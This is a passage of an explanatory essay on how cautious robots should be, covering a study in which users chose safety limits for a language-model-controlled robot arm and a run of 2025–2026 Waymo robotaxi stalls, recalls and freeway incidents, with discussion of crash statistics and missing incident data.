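In one study, 18 people each watched a demonstration of the three sets and chose one for a task in which the arm handed them a screwdriver. Nine chose intermediate, nine chose expert and nobody chose beginner. Sixteen of the 18 had experience in robotics, so visitors to a hospital might choose differently.

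The study doesn't show whether a language model chooses safety limits well, because the participants chose the limits and the model received them as fixed. Ninety-four percent of participants preferred Text2Interaction to an earlier system, but they were comparing how the arm presented the screwdriver.

Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to make up solutions for requests unlike the examples in their prompt. Making the model choose from a list reduces the harm, but a mode on the list can still be wrong for the situation. The expert set allows contact at 0.20 m/s, about twice the speed calculated earlier for a sharp edge that traps a hand. A query took 29 seconds on average, so the model can choose a mode before a task but can't react to someone who walks up during it.

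### Who may turn the dial

The person who gains from a faster robot is often not the one at risk. A packer waiting for parts may want the expert setting, but the extra danger falls on a colleague who walks past. It seems reasonable to let anyone nearby make the robot more cautious, but let only the person responsible for the installation make it less cautious, and only within limits that have passed a safety test.

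*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a mobile robot whose users can add safety rules by speaking but can't cancel the built-in ones. For example, when a user tells the robot to avoid the area surrounded by caution tape, a vision-language model finds the area in the camera image, and the safety filter then keeps the robot out of it. In a test with real tape, the robot took 26.2 seconds to reach its goal when it avoided the taped area, compared with 17.6 seconds when it drove straight through.

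Even if users can only make the robot more cautious, their requests can cause needless detours. In a simulated home gym, asking the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights" blocked off an area 0.83 times the correct size, while asking it to avoid the "exercise station" blocked off an area four times too large. The method also has no step for removing blocked-off areas, and a robot would need one after a few weeks of such requests.

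*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) applies a similar principle to a robot's actions. Its monitor rates the current risk and looks up the permitted actions in a table, which allows all four at the lowest risk and only one in an emergency. When the risk is low, the robot can still take a stricter action than necessary, such as a protective stop. A user's preference can therefore decide between permitted actions but can't add one. A mathematical proof shows that the monitor follows its table, but whoever deploys the robot still has to check the thresholds between risk levels. Keeping a stop available at all times also assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't true when the robot is in an emergency exit.

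Users should not be able to reduce the robot's separation from people below what the standard formula requires, raise contact forces above the limits for the human body, set γ higher than the brakes and delays allow, or choose a setting that has not passed its collision test. They can safely have more control over how long the robot waits, how much extra clearance it keeps, and how fast it moves below the permitted speed.

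### The case for one fixed setting

An installer may have good reasons not to offer a dial. A single setting needs only one proof of safety. Testing three settings took 1,800 trials in the warehouse example, and a continuous dial includes values that nobody has tested. Testing only the loosest value is not quite enough, because a stricter setting with a low γ can make a robot slow to retreat, and some simulated pedestrians walk into robots that stop early. Changing the setting mid-movement can also create situations that tests of single settings don't cover.

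People can learn what to expect from a robot that always behaves the same way. In Text2Interaction, the expert limits let the joints turn eight times as fast as the beginner limits. Someone used to the beginner limits might reach in at the wrong moment after a colleague has switched the robot to the expert limits.

A fixed setting has to be strict enough for the worst situation the robot will meet, so it causes needless stops in easier ones, and frequent stops tempt workers to disable the safeguard. The standard separation rule is also fixed, but it avoids many needless stops because the speed it permits changes with the distance between the robot and people. An installer can certify that rule once and let users choose any pace below the permitted speed. This is probably the best arrangement for most workplaces, since keeping the arm from hitting someone then doesn't depend on the judgement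 of a hurried worker or a language model.

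## Robotaxis that stop in traffic

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, can hit someone if it fails to stop, but an unnecessary stop can block an ambulance. Its operator cannot train everyone on the road, whereas a company that installs a robot arm can train the people who work beside it and choose a safety rule that suits one room.

The best-documented robotaxis belong to Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that they operated in 15 US cities by November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,488 cars. During 2025 and 2026, some of these cars failed to move when they should have, and others failed to stop.

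Outsiders know much more about why Waymo's cars moved wrongly than about why they stalled. When Waymo recalled cars for moving wrongly, it had to describe the defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. (Waymo owns all the cars, so a recall usually means that it updates their software.) Most public information about the stalls comes from police, bystanders and reporters.

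### Cars that stood still

In a video posted in May 2026, a woman waits behind two Waymos while a traffic light turns green ten times. Wilson (2026) reports in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* that the wait lasted 50 minutes and that she called 911. The video can't show why the cars didn't move, and each possible cause needs a different fix. The driving software may have failed to restart, as in the inertia problem, or a fixed rule may have kept the cars stopped. They may also have been waiting for remote staff, or have lost their connection.

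A robotaxi stopped by an empty battery also looks like one stopped for another reason. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes a jam after the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Waymos stood in the road and in crowded intersections, some apparently with flat batteries, and Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to remove them. If that account is right, the cars had good reason to stop at first, because the traffic ahead wasn't moving, but then couldn't leave when it did. A larger battery reserve might have helped, but a bolder driving policy would not have. That same weekend, two other Waymos caught fire after driving over small fireworks in the street.

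Waymos also froze in large numbers during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. SFist, a local news site, reported at the time that the cars were waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do at intersections. Such a system can work well for months and then fail all at once. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has 50 remote staff who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send 20 requests a minute and hardly wait. In a power cut, every car sends a request at every dark traffic light, and the lights are a minute's drive apart. Each car then gets an answer only once every eight minutes and stands still for seven of them.

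Doubling the staff in this example would cut the standstill to three minutes out of four. Letting the cars go without asking would end it, but whether that adds risk depends on how often the staff overrule the car's planned action. If they almost never do, asking delays the cars and prevents very little. An operator can calculate that rate from its own records, and should probably do so before the next power cut.

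These stops have affected people outside the cars. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of alleged incidents of all kinds, drawn from police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and other records. City leaders in Austin said that Waymos obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. San Francisco officials said that police frequently respond to calls about stalled robotaxis. A cyclist is suing Waymo over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered when she collided with Waymos blocking a bike lane.

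California has since written rules aimed partly at this kind of harm. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. Both rules should help when a working car is in the way. But a car with a flat battery can't leave a zone, and a company that answers a call within 30 seconds may take longer to move the car.

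### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the fault to software features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way.

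Those features had existed for some time without causing this problem. It began with a software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, which changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. A measure against one kind of needless obstruction therefore became dangerous when engineers changed a different part of the system. Replaying recorded school-bus encounters with the new release might have exposed the problem, if the recordings included the situations that trigger it.

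Waymo updated the 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The update doesn't seem to have solved the wider problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint that a Waymo drove on while a student was still in the road, and that the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended". A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Those violations may have had other causes, since the 2025 report covers one fault and a car can pass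 a bus for several reasons.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents recurred after each attempt to stop them.

| When in 2026 | Reported entries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began to return on 25 June |
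| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then left freeways in every city |

Waymo gave its account of the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp closure signs, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones marking off a lane. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. It doesn't say how many cars failed to recognise the zone, or how many recognised it but treated another danger as worse.

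The June update addressed both possibilities by improving recognition, giving work zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowing the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a work zone. Cars entered work zones eight more times in October and early November. According to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the update on 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

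California's order also cited a robotaxi's attempt to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back while someone clears the road ahead. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a Waymo that edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, hesitated until an officer closed the gap, and then rejoined the queue. Potter dates this to 6 November, but Rivers places it a day after the three cars entered the work zone, which would make it 10 November. The date matters because on 6 November the car may not yet have had that day's update.

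The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will last until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and in late November it was still working on a fix.

### Losing sight of an officer, and driving into floods

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, over how its cars respond at intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car probably moved off once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo had finished updating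 the software on 6 November.

A driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry remembers being told to wait. But a car that remembered the last signal for too long would cause trouble, because the officer may since have waved it on or left. Hogan adds in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the person waving may not be a police officer, or may be sending the car onto a road it isn't allowed to use.

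Flooding led to another recall, in May 2026. On faster roads, a Waymo that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could slow down instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo restricted the weather conditions in which its cars may operate and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

### Are caution and assertiveness two ends of one dial?

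A fleet can both stop needlessly and drive into work zones even if a single setting controls how cautious it is. The detector in the earlier example missed 2% of real hazards and stopped in 5% of harmless cases at the same setting. Any robot with imperfect sensors makes both kinds of mistake, and changing the setting only changes how many of each it makes. To judge whether a single setting is involved, the causes of the failures are better evidence than the fact that both kinds occur.

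| Failure | Cause, as far as known | Would more caution everywhere have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on past school buses | The software calculated that the car was in the way | Probably, but cars would then block more priority vehicles |
| Entering freeway work zones | Too much weight on other hazards, or failure to recognise the zone | Not reliably |
| Slowing but not stopping for floods | The response to a detected hazard was too weak | Yes, though stopping on a fast road has its own risks |
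| Moving at a hand-directed intersection | The car lost sight of the officer | Perhaps, if it then waited |
| Freezing in the power cut | Reported waits for remote confirmation | No, it might have caused more questions |
| Blocking the road on 4 July | Apparently flat batteries | No |

The flood recall best fits the idea of a general setting that trades responsiveness for caution. The car had detected the danger but responded too weakly. A stronger response would have been safer, though it would also have meant stopping for some puddles. The school-bus fault also involves a trade-off, between staying put and clearing the way, but Waymo could settle it for school buses alone, without making its cars more hesitant elsewhere.

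The work zone incidents fit the trade-off between caution and responsiveness least well. Waymo says some cars may have entered work zones while trying to avoid something else. Making such a car equally more cautious about every hazard wouldn't change the order of its priorities, and it might swerve through the cones even more readily. More caution also wouldn't help a car that doesn't recognise a work zone, unless it slows down for anything unfamiliar. The June update did a version of this by slowing the car whenever it might be in a work zone.

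Caution therefore has many settings, each for a particular rule or hazard, and some of the worst failures didn't depend on any of them. Recognising cones better or keeping more charge in the battery can shift the trade-off curve. Less cautious driving in general would probably have got a few stalled cars moving sooner, but it wouldn't have helped the cars with flat batteries and might well have added to the school-bus violations.

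Waymo has also repeatedly responded by withdrawing service. Keeping cars off freeways removes the risk of entering a closed freeway lane, and tighter weather limits keep them away from many floods, but riders get slower trips or no trip at all. Trading service for safety in this way is sensible while nobody knows whether the repair works. If it doesn't work, the risk returns when service resumes, as happened in the autumn of 2026.

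### Comparing crashes with human drivers

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats while reporting the November recalls. The recalls don't contradict that figure, because Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane events or from the school-bus fault in its 2025 recall, so those incidents wouldn't raise its crash rate. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance wouldn't raise it either, even if the delay harms the patient.

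The figure comes from the company itself, and a percentage of this kind is hard to judge without knowing how many miles it covers and what counts as serious. Transport Topics quotes a statement that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving. That sounds like plenty, but serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 of them over 100 million miles on the same roads, and the robotaxis had one. That is 95% fewer. A count of one, however, is compatible with a long-run average of anything from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true reduction could lie anywhere between 72% and 99.9%. Even the low end would be a large benefit. (The 20 is invented to show the arithmetic.)

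The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. A robotaxi that avoids freeways and doesn't drive in storms should be compared with people driving on city streets in decent weather. Drunk drivers also make the human average worse than a sober taxi driver's record. Waymo says it uses statistically comparable human benchmarks, according to Claims Journal, but an outside analyst would need the mileage by road type, city and time of day to check that.

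Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers on particular faults. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The comparison helps in judging the overall danger on the road, but it doesn't excuse a fault that, unlike human drivers' mistakes, can be removed from the whole fleet with one software update.

### What incident records can't show

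Even one obstructed emergency response shows that a robotaxi can harm other people by stopping, but the records don't show how often this happens.

Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, which is probably true. In November 2025, Waymo said it was already providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County alone, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. At that pace, the 11 closed-lane events between 1 October and 9 November 2026 amount to fewer than one per 100,000 rides. But errors per ride are a poor measure here, because most rides never go near a closed freeway lane. Road crews would care about errors per closure, a rate that depends on how many closures the fleet came across. It would be about one in 900 if the fleet came across 10,000 closures in those 40 days, and one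 in nine if it came across 100.

Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June update helped, because the same figure is missing. Waymo reported 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but not how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period. The fleet was also growing. The school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars and the closed-lane recall 4,488, so incidents could have risen by almost half with no change in how the cars drove.

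The 13 incidents recorded in spring also clustered on three days, with seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, whereas human drivers mostly misread signs one at a time. The 13 incidents may therefore reflect only a few distinct errors. That would leave engineers less to repair, but it wouldn't help a road crew that has several cars come through in one night.

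Many events never reach the public record. The first known case of the 2025 school-bus fault led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. If nobody films a stall and it ends before anyone calls the police, there is no record of it outside the company. But a video with four million views can make problems from one evening look like a trend.

A city could learn much more from a short table. Each month, an operator would report its trips and miles, how many times its cars stopped in a traffic lane for more than, say, two minutes with the way ahead clear, and how long each stop lasted. For each stop, it would also report the cause from the car's log and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. For closed lanes and school buses, it would report how many the cars encountered and how many they handled incorrectly.
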